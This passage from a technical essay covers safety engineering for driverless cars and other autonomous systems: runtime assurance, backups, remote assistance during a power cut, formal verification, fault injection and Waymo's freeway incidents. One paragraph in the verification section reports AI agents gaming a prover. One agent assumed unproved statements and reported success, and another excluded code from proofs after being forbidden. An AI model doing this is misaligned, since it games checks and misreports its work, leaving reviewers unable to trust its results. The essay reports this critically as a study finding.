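If it waits until the gap is 50 metres, the car hits the lorry at about 8.5 m/s, or 31 km/h, even though the simple controller works perfectly.

In an aircraft, the simple controller needs a different manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

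### How the arrangement can fail

The calculation above depends on how hard the car is assumed to brake. On a slippery road that halves the braking, the car needs about 112 metres, so a switch set for 59 metres acts far too late. Setting it permanently for ice would be safe but would often hand control to the simple controller on dry days. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) proposes adjusting the recoverable set to current conditions as the system runs. That helps if the car can measure how slippery the road is, which is difficult before braking.

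Shared sensors are another weakness. If the switch gets its distances from the same camera as the main controller, neither will detect a lorry that the camera misses. Shared interpretation creates the same problem. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software detected the woman but predicted that she would stay out of the SUV's way. A switch that relied on that prediction would have left the main controller in charge, while one that measured her changing position itself might not have.

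The parts may also share a computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety argument holds only if the switch and the simple controller run in every control cycle. If an operating system fault crashes either of them, proofs about their logic no longer guarantee safety.

Finally, the backup may be less well assured than the argument requires. Engineers disagree about whether they have to verify it in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that they don't if the switch checks the backup's plans as the system runs. The backup proposes a sequence of commands, and the main controller may act only if a checked sequence would still lead to safety afterwards. If the backup's next proposal is bad, the switch uses the last good one. The method kept simulated F-16s apart even though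 their neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Engineers must instead verify the checker and its model of the aircraft, which is reasonable because a checker is usually simpler than a controller.

*AutoAgent0* (October 2026), a driving system, departs further from the original idea. Fixed rules check each path the main driving software proposes. If no path passes, a general-purpose AI model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or steering round an obstacle, and the same rules check its choice. In simulation, this design raised the success rate of all three driving programs tested. However, AI models also help to decide which detected objects are real before the rules apply. If they wrongly discard a pedestrian, the rules can approve a path through that person. If the system finds no acceptable manoeuvre, it stops, and this stop is closer to a Simplex backup than the AI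 model is.

### Backups in a driverless car

A driverless car needs backups for computing, power, braking and steering, and each can have its own shared causes. These are typical examples:

| Function | Possible backup | What could defeat both | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | A second computer that can only bring the car to a stop | The same software fault or failed cooling | A simpler, separate program with its own sensors and cooling |
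| Power | A second battery | A short circuit that drains both | A switch that isolates the faulty side |
| Braking | A second brake circuit | Ice | A lower speed, or staying off icy roads |
| Steering | A second steering motor | A jammed steering rack | Turning by braking the wheels on one side |

Extra brakes don't help on ice, because they all act through the same four tyres. For conditions that affect every brake at once, the specification has to restrict where and how fast the car drives.

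Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, compare four computing architectures for a self-driving car on motorways. They assume that each complex component fails once in 100,000 hours, that 12.5 per cent of those failures have shared causes, and that 30 per cent produce wrong commands instead of none. As a last resort, every design can use a stored stopping manoeuvre, which works 85 per cent of the time.

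| Design | How it works | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way voting | Three complete driving systems vote | Longest in service if healthy systems rarely disagree; least safe if they often do |
| One shared checker | One monitor checks a main system and a fallback, and the car stops after any failure | Second safest over 35,000 hours, but a short service life |
| Two checked layers | The main system and the fallback each have their own checker | Safest over 35,000 hours, with a fairly long service life |
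| Supervised main system (AD-EYE) | A supervisor sets limits for the main system; nothing checks the fallback | Less safe over 35,000 hours, but the likeliest to end in a safe stop eventually |

Designs that keep driving after a failure stay in service longer but allow more time for a second failure to occur. Designs that stop early depend more on the stored manoeuvre, so improving it helps them most. The model also shows how reliability can diverge from safety. When failures are more often erratic than silent, AD-EYE's average service life increases, because nothing checks the fallback and the car keeps driving when it is faulty.

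Increasing the proportion of shared causes made all four designs last longer and barely changed how often they ended safely. This seems to contradict the earlier arithmetic, but it happens because the model has no repairs. Suppose two computers have the assumed failure rates and every shared cause disables both. Over 35,000 hours, the chance that both fail for separate reasons is about 7 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for a shared cause. If mechanics find and repair every fault after each 12-hour shift, the chance per shift falls to about 1 in 90 million for separate reasons and 1 in 67,000 for a shared cause. Shared causes therefore matter far more in a well-maintained fleet, so the ranking is a better guide to how the designs behave than to what a robotaxi operator should buy. The model also counts any controlled stop as safe, wherever the car ends up.

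Duplicating everything is expensive and may be unnecessary. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) argue that the backups a car needs depend on its operational design domain, the fault, and what the car must still do afterwards. If a car has to keep driving through fog after its radar fails, its other sensors must be able to measure the speed of traffic ahead, but they can be much less capable if it only has to stop.

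They tested this on an invented car with 18 components. After each fault, the design still had enough sensing overall, but it failed six checks when they looked at each direction separately. The worst was radar failure in fog. The design passed once they required the car only to stop after it lost its cameras, lidar or radar. Even then, the rear camera was the only component they could remove outright. They could make more changes by merging or turning sensors, and the best of these saved 5.55 per cent of the cost.

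The principle is sound, and engineers who follow it must justify each backup by naming the fault it covers. The estimated savings are unreliable because every figure behind them is invented. The cost model also leaves out towing and lost service, which would rise if cars stopped more often. An operator who saves money on sensors this way relies more on safe places to stop and on people to deal with the stopped cars.

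### People as the backup

A person is a very different backup from a second computer and can often handle a situation that nobody specified. But people get distracted, as Uber's operator did. One remote assistant may also serve many cars, which works only if the cars need help at different times.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm its decision. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and delayed the replies.

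Waymo's cars waited at junctions, and some stopped in the middle of them. One resident told Fortune that five were crowding the junction outside his flat. The company paused service that evening, told its cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

Waymo says that it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. That is plausible, because requests are harmless when few cars make them. The unwritten assumption was that requests would be roughly independent, but the power cut was a common cause of requests across the whole fleet. Because of the power cut, police also had to direct traffic at some junctions, which is difficult for the cars too.

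A simple model shows how quickly such a system can clog. Suppose that 500 cars each ask for help after every 5 minutes of driving, and that staff can answer 20 requests a minute. (These figures are assumptions, not Waymo's.) If nobody had to wait, the cars would make 100 requests a minute, five times what the staff can handle. As the queue grows, more cars stand still and fewer make new requests, until the two rates match. If W is the wait in minutes, each car makes one request every 5 + W minutes, so

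500 / (5 + W) = 20, which gives W = 20

Each car then drives for 5 minutes and waits for 20, so about 400 of the 500 cars are standing still at any moment. On an ordinary day, if each car asked once every 100 minutes, the same staff would be busy only a quarter of the time and would look more than sufficient.

| Change | Wait per request | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 400 |
| Cars ask half as often | 15 minutes | 300 |
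| Twice as many staff | 7.5 minutes | 300 |
| Half the cars leave the road | 7.5 minutes | 150 |
| Cars ask a fifth as often | Close to zero | Few |

Doubling the staff at short notice is hard and still leaves 300 cars waiting, while removing four-fifths of the requests nearly clears the queue. Waymo's main remedy is reducing requests by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company also plans to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

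Fewer confirmations also mean fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo doesn't say how many of them staff confirmed, so the figure doesn't show how well the cars would have managed alone. The company could check this by comparing each car's proposal with the staff's decision. If the staff almost never overruled the cars at dark signals, the confirmations were adding delay and very little safety.

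Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. In the model, if requests arrive at random, about 250 cars are already waiting after five minutes. A manager who needs half an hour to notice the problem and call a meeting would act far too late, so the specification should set a queue length at which the fleet automatically stops accepting new trips.

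The specification should also define what a car does when it gets no reply from staff. A car waiting at a dark signal with a clear view could treat the junction as a four-way stop, while a car that may have hit somebody has to stay where it is. Staff should answer cars that are blocking a junction before cars that are parked at the kerb. The mobile network may also fail, as it did on 4 July, so these defaults have to work without it.

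Elon Musk said the power cut hadn't affected Tesla's robotaxis in San Francisco, which had human drivers on board (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). We can infer little about Tesla's software from this, but having a person in every car means that the number of helpers grows with the fleet and no car has to wait for help. A company that replaces those people with a small remote team saves money by assuming that most cars won't need help at once.

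Matthew Wansley, a law professor, wants regulators to make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. A useful exercise for a power cut would send the staff as many requests as the whole fleet could generate and measure how long the last car waits. An earthquake, Koopman's example, would be a harder test because it could knock out traffic signals, block roads and cut the phone network at the same time.

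## Checking the specification before release

A simulated power cut tests how a fleet and its staff cope with one anticipated event. Before release, engineers also need evidence about the rest of the specification. Most of that evidence comes from proofs, deliberately injected faults and miles driven. A document called a safety case combines the evidence into one argument.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
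|---|---|---|
| Proof | The program meets its specification for every input the specification covers | Whether the specification is right and its assumptions are true |
| Fault injection | How the system responds to the faults that testers chose | Faults that nobody chose |
| Driving record | How often harm occurs on average, in the conditions driven | Rare situations and new software |
| Safety case | Whether the reasons for releasing the system fit together | Whether anybody looked hard for reasons against it |

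### What a proof covers

In the notation used for the electronic handbrake, a proof about a program shows that it meets the specification S for every input, whereas a test covers only one. The proof provides no evidence for the assumptions W or the requirement R.

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that the compiled code does what an abstract specification describes and nothing more. The seL4 project also warns that formal proofs show "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the result to hold, including:

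- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as documented and stays within its operating conditions.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- No other device overwrites the kernel's memory directly.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which they could.

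The developers know that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. A program may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The developers also assume that the proof checker works, but they consider this assumption much less likely to cause trouble than the others.

With a list like this, a reviewer looking for where seL4 could still go wrong can concentrate on a few specific points instead of roughly 10,000 lines of C.

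Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, checked how well such assumptions held in three research prototypes and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. They found none in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking.

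A typical shim bug came from assuming that one network read always returns a whole request. The server crashed when a read returned only part of a request. Two of the tool bugs were more worrying because they could make the verifier accept an incorrect program.

Three systems and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the researchers may have missed other bugs. Still, the pattern is consistent with what a proof guarantees. The proofs eliminated the hard bugs in the part they covered, and most of the remaining bugs were in a few hundred lines around its edges. Fonseca and colleagues then built a test kit for those edges, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

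### How much cheaper proofs have become

Verifying seL4 took about twenty person-years, while building it took two. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to vastly reduce the labor of such verification, and less than a year later it had. Language models are well suited to this work because they can keep proposing proofs, most of them wrong, while an ordinary program checks each one.

M. Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), they report that the work took 102 days, including the time to develop the method, and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. If both worked full time, that is a little over half a person-year, or very roughly a twenty-fifth of seL4's effort per line. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two projects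 proved different things. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, but nobody has to read it because a computer checks it.

Nobody had designed xv6 to be easy to verify. Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, once told the research institute MIRI that people were unlikely to verify such a program at the time because of the cost, though this might change in five to ten years.

Tobias Philipp, who works for a German security company, had AI agents write and verify encryption software. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), he estimates that this needed 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable work by hand. He bases the estimate on one program, which took him about six hours and took a junior developer about six weeks, and he calls the comparison illustrative.

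The largest effort so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and a company called Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. (Zeldovich worked on this project as well, so the two results aren't fully independent.)

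The effort of verification hasn't fallen equally everywhere. In *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build whole verified software projects, GPT-5.5 met 87.3 per cent of the individual specifications when it wrote both code and proofs, but it often failed to finish a project. One unproved part can undermine the rest, so a project with most of its proofs complete may provide much less assurance than a fully verified one.

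### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The Anthropic project saved effort by using existing test programs instead of writing specifications. These programs feed a library random data to see whether it crashes, and the project proved that each test never fails for any input under 64 megabytes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) object in *Pre-QED* that such a test uses a library in only one way.

They illustrate this with a small invented library that reads data in chunks. Its test opens the data, reads once and closes it, and a proof shows that this can't crash. If a program reads 64 bytes of data in chunks of 40, the second read should return the remaining 24 bytes. Instead, the library copies 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover this bug because the test reads only once.

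Lim and colleagues have published replacement tests for 29 libraries. The new tests allow any legal sequence of calls. They are harder to prove, and the group has left the proofs as a challenge for others. Nobody will know how many of the verified libraries have a bug of this kind until somebody attempts those proofs.

In Philipp's project, an AI agent put two fields in the wrong order when it derived the keys for a secure connection. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order, and the fault appeared only when the program exchanged data with one written by someone else. The project also had a routine that was correct for the smallest version of an encryption scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Published test values revealed this error.

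The agents also cheated. When one couldn't prove some statements, it told the prover to assume they were true and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, an agent excluded pieces of code from the proof. A human reviewer caught the first evasion, but automatically banning the second wasn't practical because some code has to stay outside the proof. Anyone who receives an AI-written proof should therefore ask for a list of everything it assumes or leaves out.

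Now that proofs are easier to produce, the specification is the main source of error where a proof covers all the code, more or less by elimination. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) concludes that reviewing and testing specifications now matters more than ever, since a proof checker can't detect a mistake in the statement it checks. Errors in translating between ordinary and formal language had seemed "a manageable risk" to Kleppmann. Philipp's examples partly support this view, because outside checks caught both mistakes, but they also show that somebody has to run those checks.

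Most software has no such proof, though. Even in Philipp's collection, the programs that set up secure connections are proven only not to crash or read the wrong memory. The part of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians is even harder to verify. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that even a small language model is far too large for verification tools. A driving network may be smaller, but to prove that it recognises every pedestrian, someone would first have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

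### Would proofs prevent accidents?

Leveson thinks accidents come from flawed requirements, so she claims that formal verification would have prevented none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen. By contrast, some advocates of proof think that a complex system without a safety proof is very likely to be unsafe, and that capable AI systems will find any weaknesses it has.

Four accidents from earlier sections provide a small test of Leveson's claim.

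| Accident | Would a proof have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Warsaw, 1993 | No, because the braking logic met its specification |
| Tempe, 2018 | No, for the same reason |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Only if the engineers had used the new rocket's trajectory, or had acted on a warning they had already dismissed |
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Probably, if somebody had first required that an X-ray-strength beam never fire without its target |

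The claim holds up well for the first two. For Ariane 5, a prover would have flagged that three numbers might not fit their format. The engineers already knew this and had decided it couldn't happen. If they had been required to write that decision down as an assumption about speed, someone reusing the software might have noticed it, but there would have been no guarantee.

The Therac-25's software lacked a requirement, so Leveson could rightly say that the fault was in the requirements. But the missing requirement is one sentence long, and anyone attempting a proof would have had to ask what to prove. An attempt to prove that requirement would have failed on the race condition, which years of testing and use had not revealed. Leveson's rule also becomes hard to refute if every accident counts as evidence of an incomplete requirement. It is safer to say that verification prevents few accidents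 by itself, but that people who attempt it sometimes discover requirements they had forgotten.

Her sample, like her evidence on risk assessments, leaves out accidents that somebody prevented. It also leaves out data theft through programming errors, because she mostly studies physical systems that engineers had tested heavily before use.

The advocates' claim that unproved systems are very likely unsafe is too strong for physical systems. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that no physical system in use has a formal guarantee of the kind the advocates want. If so, airliners show that testing, backups and decades of correcting mistakes can make a complex system safe enough without one.

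Their argument is much stronger for software under attack. A fault that appears once in a billion random inputs may never matter on the road, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. The bugs that Claude found in widely used libraries are the kind that attackers look for. A robotaxi company would do well to prove the correctness of the code that receives messages from outside the car, even if it can't prove much about the driving.

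Klein suggests judging where a proof is worth having by separating uncertainty about whether the program is correct from uncertainty about the world. Following the computer scientist John Rushby, he told MIRI that a proof reduces only the first. If a programming error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident during a car's life, and a false assumption about the world has a 1 in 100 chance, a perfect proof reduces the total risk by about 9 per cent. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would reduce the risk by about 91 per cent.

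The two sides come closest to agreeing on systems that need only a simple rule. Hatfield-Dodds attacked a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that their products are safe for humans. He thinks this would take about a thousand years of progress in biology, and he is right if the proposal is as he describes it. Omohundro has since defended a narrower version, in which the machine must prove only that a sequence is on a list approved by biologists. A computer can check that easily. Safety then depends on whether the biologists' list is right, much as the safety of the Simplex arrangement depends on how hard the car can actually brake. This moves the problem, as Hatfield-Dodds says of such schemes, but biologists may be able to solve it.

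### Injecting faults

A proof that a car stops after losing a sensor relies on a model of the car. Fault injection tries it on the car, or on a simulation of it. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. List the faults to inject, normally from the hazard analysis, and choose how severe each one is.
2. Run the scenario with no fault, to record normal behaviour and count false alarms.
3. Run it again and introduce the fault at a chosen moment for a chosen time, for example by freezing a camera image for two seconds as the car enters a junction.
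4. Record whether the system detected the fault, how long that took, what it did and where the car ended up.
5. Repeat with other moments, durations and combinations.

The danger of a fault depends heavily on when it occurs. A frozen image is harmless while a car waits at a red light but dangerous two seconds after the light changes. Injecting faults at random times wastes most test runs on harmless moments, so testers often choose moments when recovery is hardest.

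Engineers usually judge a fault-injection test by coverage, the share of injected faults that the system handled safely. If the system handles all of 1,000 faults chosen at random from a list, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would handle at least 99.7 per cent of the list. That figure doesn't cover faults missing from the list. A car that handles every sensor fault may never have been tested with map faults, such as the mislabelled lane edge that kept the Cruise car moving.

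Testers can sometimes check every case. The three-bit mode code from the earlier example has only 15 possible single-bit flips, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. A whole car has too many combinations to test them all. Testing 50 faults one at a time, across 20 road situations, 10 starting moments and 5 durations, takes 50,000 runs. At a minute each, they would take a single simulator about five weeks.

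*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) injects faults into the instructions that tell a simulated car where to go, whereas most fault injection for cars targets sensors, computers or actuators. The car had to pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and reach its goal before its fuel ran out. The faults made it skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or lose so much time that it could no longer finish. These failures do not necessarily cause a crash, so a monitor that checks only for collisions could miss them.

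Their own monitor predicts the next few steps of each instruction. If these would break a driving rule or make the trip impossible, a fallback controller takes over, slows down and follows the lane. They tested each method in 108 runs.

| Method | Trips completed | Runs with a restricted-area violation |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 31% |
| Simplex-style monitor for driving safety | 44% | 31% |
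| Monitor that predicts driving safety only | 48% | 31% |
| Monitor that also predicts whether the trip can succeed | 73% | 15% |

The improvement from 44 to 73 per cent is too large to be chance, though the 108 runs used only three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, so they were not fully independent. In a separate trial of 36 runs, with a neural network choosing the manoeuvres, success also rose, from 28 to 75 per cent. The driving-safety monitors detected no trip faults, but this was certain in advance because they were not designed to detect them.

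In all 30 of the new monitor's failed runs, the fallback started but wasn't enough. Tsai and Hariri conclude that detection generally works and recovery is the weak point. Their count only partly supports this, because the monitor detected the fault late or never in nine of the 30 runs. The fallback was supposed to preserve driving safety, but 24 of the 30 runs included a driving-safety failure.

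The monitor has to predict far enough ahead. The car completed 52 per cent of trips when the monitor predicted one step ahead and 72 per cent when it predicted four. Predicting further ahead made almost no difference. The experiment used a simple motorway simulator with invented checkpoints, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how a real robotaxi would perform. It does show why a test plan should include instructions that are wrong but look safe, such as telling a car with a low battery to wait in a jam, which breaks no rule about collisions.

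### How many miles are enough

Fault injection doesn't measure how often faults occur in traffic, so a company has to estimate that from miles driven. The earlier rule for fault-free testing works for miles as well as hours. After n miles without an event, the 95 per cent upper limit on the event's rate is about 3/n per mile, because at that rate n miles would produce three events on average, and the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent.

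NHTSA's early estimates for 2025 put US traffic deaths at about 1.1 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet's rate is lower, the company would need

3 / (1.1 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 270 million miles

without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 430 million. Waymo's 4,488 cars could cover 270 million miles in roughly eleven months if each averaged 15 mph for 12 hours a day, which are assumptions.

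A good fleet can easily fail this test. If its cars were twice as safe as the average, the expected number of deaths in 270 million miles would still be 1.5, and the chance of having none would be only 22 per cent. A company that promised to pass at the first attempt would therefore be relying on luck.

The national death rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. A fleet that counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars, whoever caused it, will look worse by comparison. Waymo's count would then include a January 2025 crash in San Francisco, in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed somebody in another car.

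Software updates cause a bigger problem. If the fleet gets new software every month, each version drives about 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on that version's death rate is about 12 per 100 million miles, eleven times the national rate. Engineers who want to include miles driven on older versions have to argue that the update didn't make anything worse, and those miles can't show that. In practice, companies look at less serious crashes, which are common enough to count.

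### Waymo's crash record

The 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes that Rivers quotes comes from a comparison that Waymo updates as its mileage grows. Its researchers described the method in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million driverless miles on surface streets in four cities. They counted every crash above a given severity, regardless of fault. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes in the same areas, gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, and adjusted for unreported injuries.

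On that basis, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. Such crashes were so rare that the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 39 to 99 per cent. Even the low end would be a large improvement. The result for injuries of any severity is much more precise because it is based on many more crashes.

One fair objection is that Waymo employees did the analysis, although the company publishes its crash data, so others can repeat the calculation. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes, which is appropriate for judging whether robotaxis make streets safer, but not whether a robotaxi drives better than a sober person in a new car. The 2025 results don't cover freeways, where crashes are more severe. Comparing crashes also leaves out incidents such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance.

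I still expect the basic finding to hold, because none of these objections comes close to explaining an 85 per cent difference. The more serious limitation is that an average can hide a repeated failure, such as Waymo's repeated entry into closed freeway lanes.

Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes in 100 million miles, and a robotaxi fleet has one in ordinary driving over the same distance. The fleet also meets a closed lane once in every million miles and enters it half the time, and one in 50 of those entries leads to a serious crash.

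| Over 100 million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Closed lanes encountered | 100 | 100 |
| Closed lanes entered | 0.1 | 50 |
| Serious crashes from entering | 0.002 | 1 |
| All serious crashes | 20 | 2 |

The robotaxis have 90 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall, but they are 500 times as dangerous at a closed lane. There is a 36 per cent chance that none of their 50 wrong entries into closed lanes has caused a serious crash so far, in which case the problem does not appear in the crash record. Anyone who counted wrong entries would have noticed it within the first few million miles.

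Both statements about this fleet are true. The average is a good reason to let the cars keep driving, but the closed-lane rule should still be fixed because that would prevent half of the fleet's remaining serious crashes.

### Safety cases

Somebody has to decide whether all this evidence is enough. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, requires developers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The standard lists topics the argument has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a design or a number of test miles.

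Part of a robotaxi's safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** After hitting something that may be a person, the car stays still until somebody has confirmed that nobody is under it.
- **Claim 1:** The car detects every such collision. *Evidence:* crash tests with dummies at several speeds and angles.
- **Claim 2:** The software then holds the brakes until it receives a release. *Evidence:* a proof, and fault injection on the brake commands.
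- **Claim 3:** The person who gives the release can tell whether anybody is under the car. *Evidence:* remote staff can see through the cameras.

Writing out the claims this way makes the weak point fairly obvious. The evidence doesn't support the third claim, because cameras on the roof and sides don't show what is under the car. Studying the proof of the second claim wouldn't reveal this gap.

In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson argues that the safety case approach is a mistake, because people can always find a way to argue that a system is safe, whether it is or not. If their goal is to show that it is safe, they concentrate on evidence that supports that conclusion, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She adds that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work, and that most of the published ones she has seen are incorrect.

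Her main example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. She overstates the official inquiry's findings when she says it placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. The inquiry harshly criticized how the Nimrod's safety case was written, largely by people who assumed that an aircraft with a long record must already be safe. But it also blamed old design flaws and cost-cutting, and it recommended shortening and improving safety cases instead of abolishing them.

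The bias is still real, and long experience without an accident strengthens it. An independent assessor helps, but less if the developer chooses and pays the assessor. A stronger remedy is to have a second team argue that the system is unsafe, with access to the same data and credit for every flaw it finds. Leveson would go further and certify on the basis of a hazard analysis, because analysts looking for ways the system could cause an accident have a different goal from people defending a product. Safety cases and hazard analyses can share most of their work. If a safety case takes its claims from a hazard analysis, it at least starts with a list of what could go wrong.

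Long arguments are also more likely to contain a false claim. If a safety case needs 20 independent claims and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is only 82 per cent. Developers should therefore say which claims could be false without changing the conclusion, and what observation would show that a claim is false. For the third claim above, that might be a single case of a remote assistant releasing a car with something still under it.

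### Questions for a reviewer

1. What harm does each safety requirement prevent, and which known hazards have no requirement?
2. What does the specification assume, and what must the system do when each assumption fails?
3. What exactly does each proof state, and which code does it leave out?
4. Who checked the specification against something its author didn't write, such as a standard, a rival's product or an accident report?
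5. Which faults did testers inject, at what moments, and where did the car end up?
6. How many of the miles did this version of the software drive, and in which conditions?
7. Which mistakes happen repeatedly without causing a crash, and who counts them?
8. Who had the job of arguing against release, and what did they find?

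## Correcting the specification after release

A specification can pass every check before release and still contain mistakes that appear only when thousands of cars are on the road. After an incident, the company has to find the mistake, correct it and see whether the correction worked. Waymo's cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes and passing stopped school buses after software updates meant to prevent both.

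### What to do after an incident

1. Keep the cars away from the situation while engineers investigate, everywhere that the same software drives.
2. Reconstruct what the car detected, what it inferred and what it did.
3. Decide whether the program broke the specification, an assumption was false, a degraded mode was missing or a constraint was wrong.
4. Work out what class of situations the incident belongs to, and correct the specification for the whole class.
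5. Check the correction against the other safety constraints, since it may break one of them.
6. Before letting the cars back, write down what result would show that the correction has failed, and what the company will do then.

For the third step, it helps to ask how each kind of mistake could have produced the incident, in this case a robotaxi in a closed freeway lane.

| What was wrong | How the car got there | What to correct |
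|---|---|---|
| The program broke the specification | The specification required the car to stay out, but a bug let it in | The program, and the tests that missed the bug |
| An assumption was false | The specification assumed that the map shows every closure, and this one was missing | The assumptions, with a response for when this one fails |
| A degraded mode was missing | The car noticed the cones too late and had no rule for getting out | The modes, so that the car slows down, leaves and calls for help |
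| A constraint was wrong | The specification ranked avoiding slow traffic above staying out of closed lanes | The constraint or its ranking |

One incident can fit several rows. Investigators who find a bug and stop there may leave a false assumption in place.

### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The events in this table up to June come from Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, and the later ones come mostly from Rivers and from Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

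| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car drives past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
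| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | California's order and Waymo's nationwide halt become public |
| 19 November | Waymo recalls 4,488 vehicles, with the final remedy unfinished |

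In Phoenix, the cars entered work zones after missing signs for planned work, so an accurate list of planned closures might have kept them out. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones. For those entries, Waymo's report gives the two explanations mentioned earlier, a wrong priority "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone. The first is a wrong constraint, while the second means that the car can't detect closures as well as the specification assumed. The report doesn't specify how many of the seven entries each one explains, and the form's separate field for the cause is empty.

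Waymo first described its remedy to NHTSA in a version of the report dated 17 June, promising little more than better performance around construction zones. The 2 July version is more specific. The new software recognises the zones better, gives them a higher priority and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to let remote staff help a car that has entered one. Slowing the car is probably the best of these changes, because it works however the car got in. Waymo resumed freeway rides for passengers in stages, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The eleven incidents of October and November happened after that.

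All 13 spring entries happened on just three dates. We would expect this from cars with identical software, since a closure that confuses one will probably confuse the next. A simple precaution is therefore to have the fleet avoid a stretch of road as soon as one car enters a closed lane there, which works even before anyone knows the cause. If the seven Bay Area cars all entered the same closure, and staff had noticed the first one within minutes, this could have kept out as many as six.

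Each correction also covered a wider class of situations. In June the defect concerned freeway construction zones, and in November it concerned closed freeway lanes, which can include lanes closed after a crash. Even the November description may be too narrow. California's order cites three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and another that tried to pass police on Interstate 280 the next day. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Neither a rule about cones nor a strictly read rule about closed lanes would have helped there. The wider class that includes all these cases is road space that police or road workers are keeping clear.

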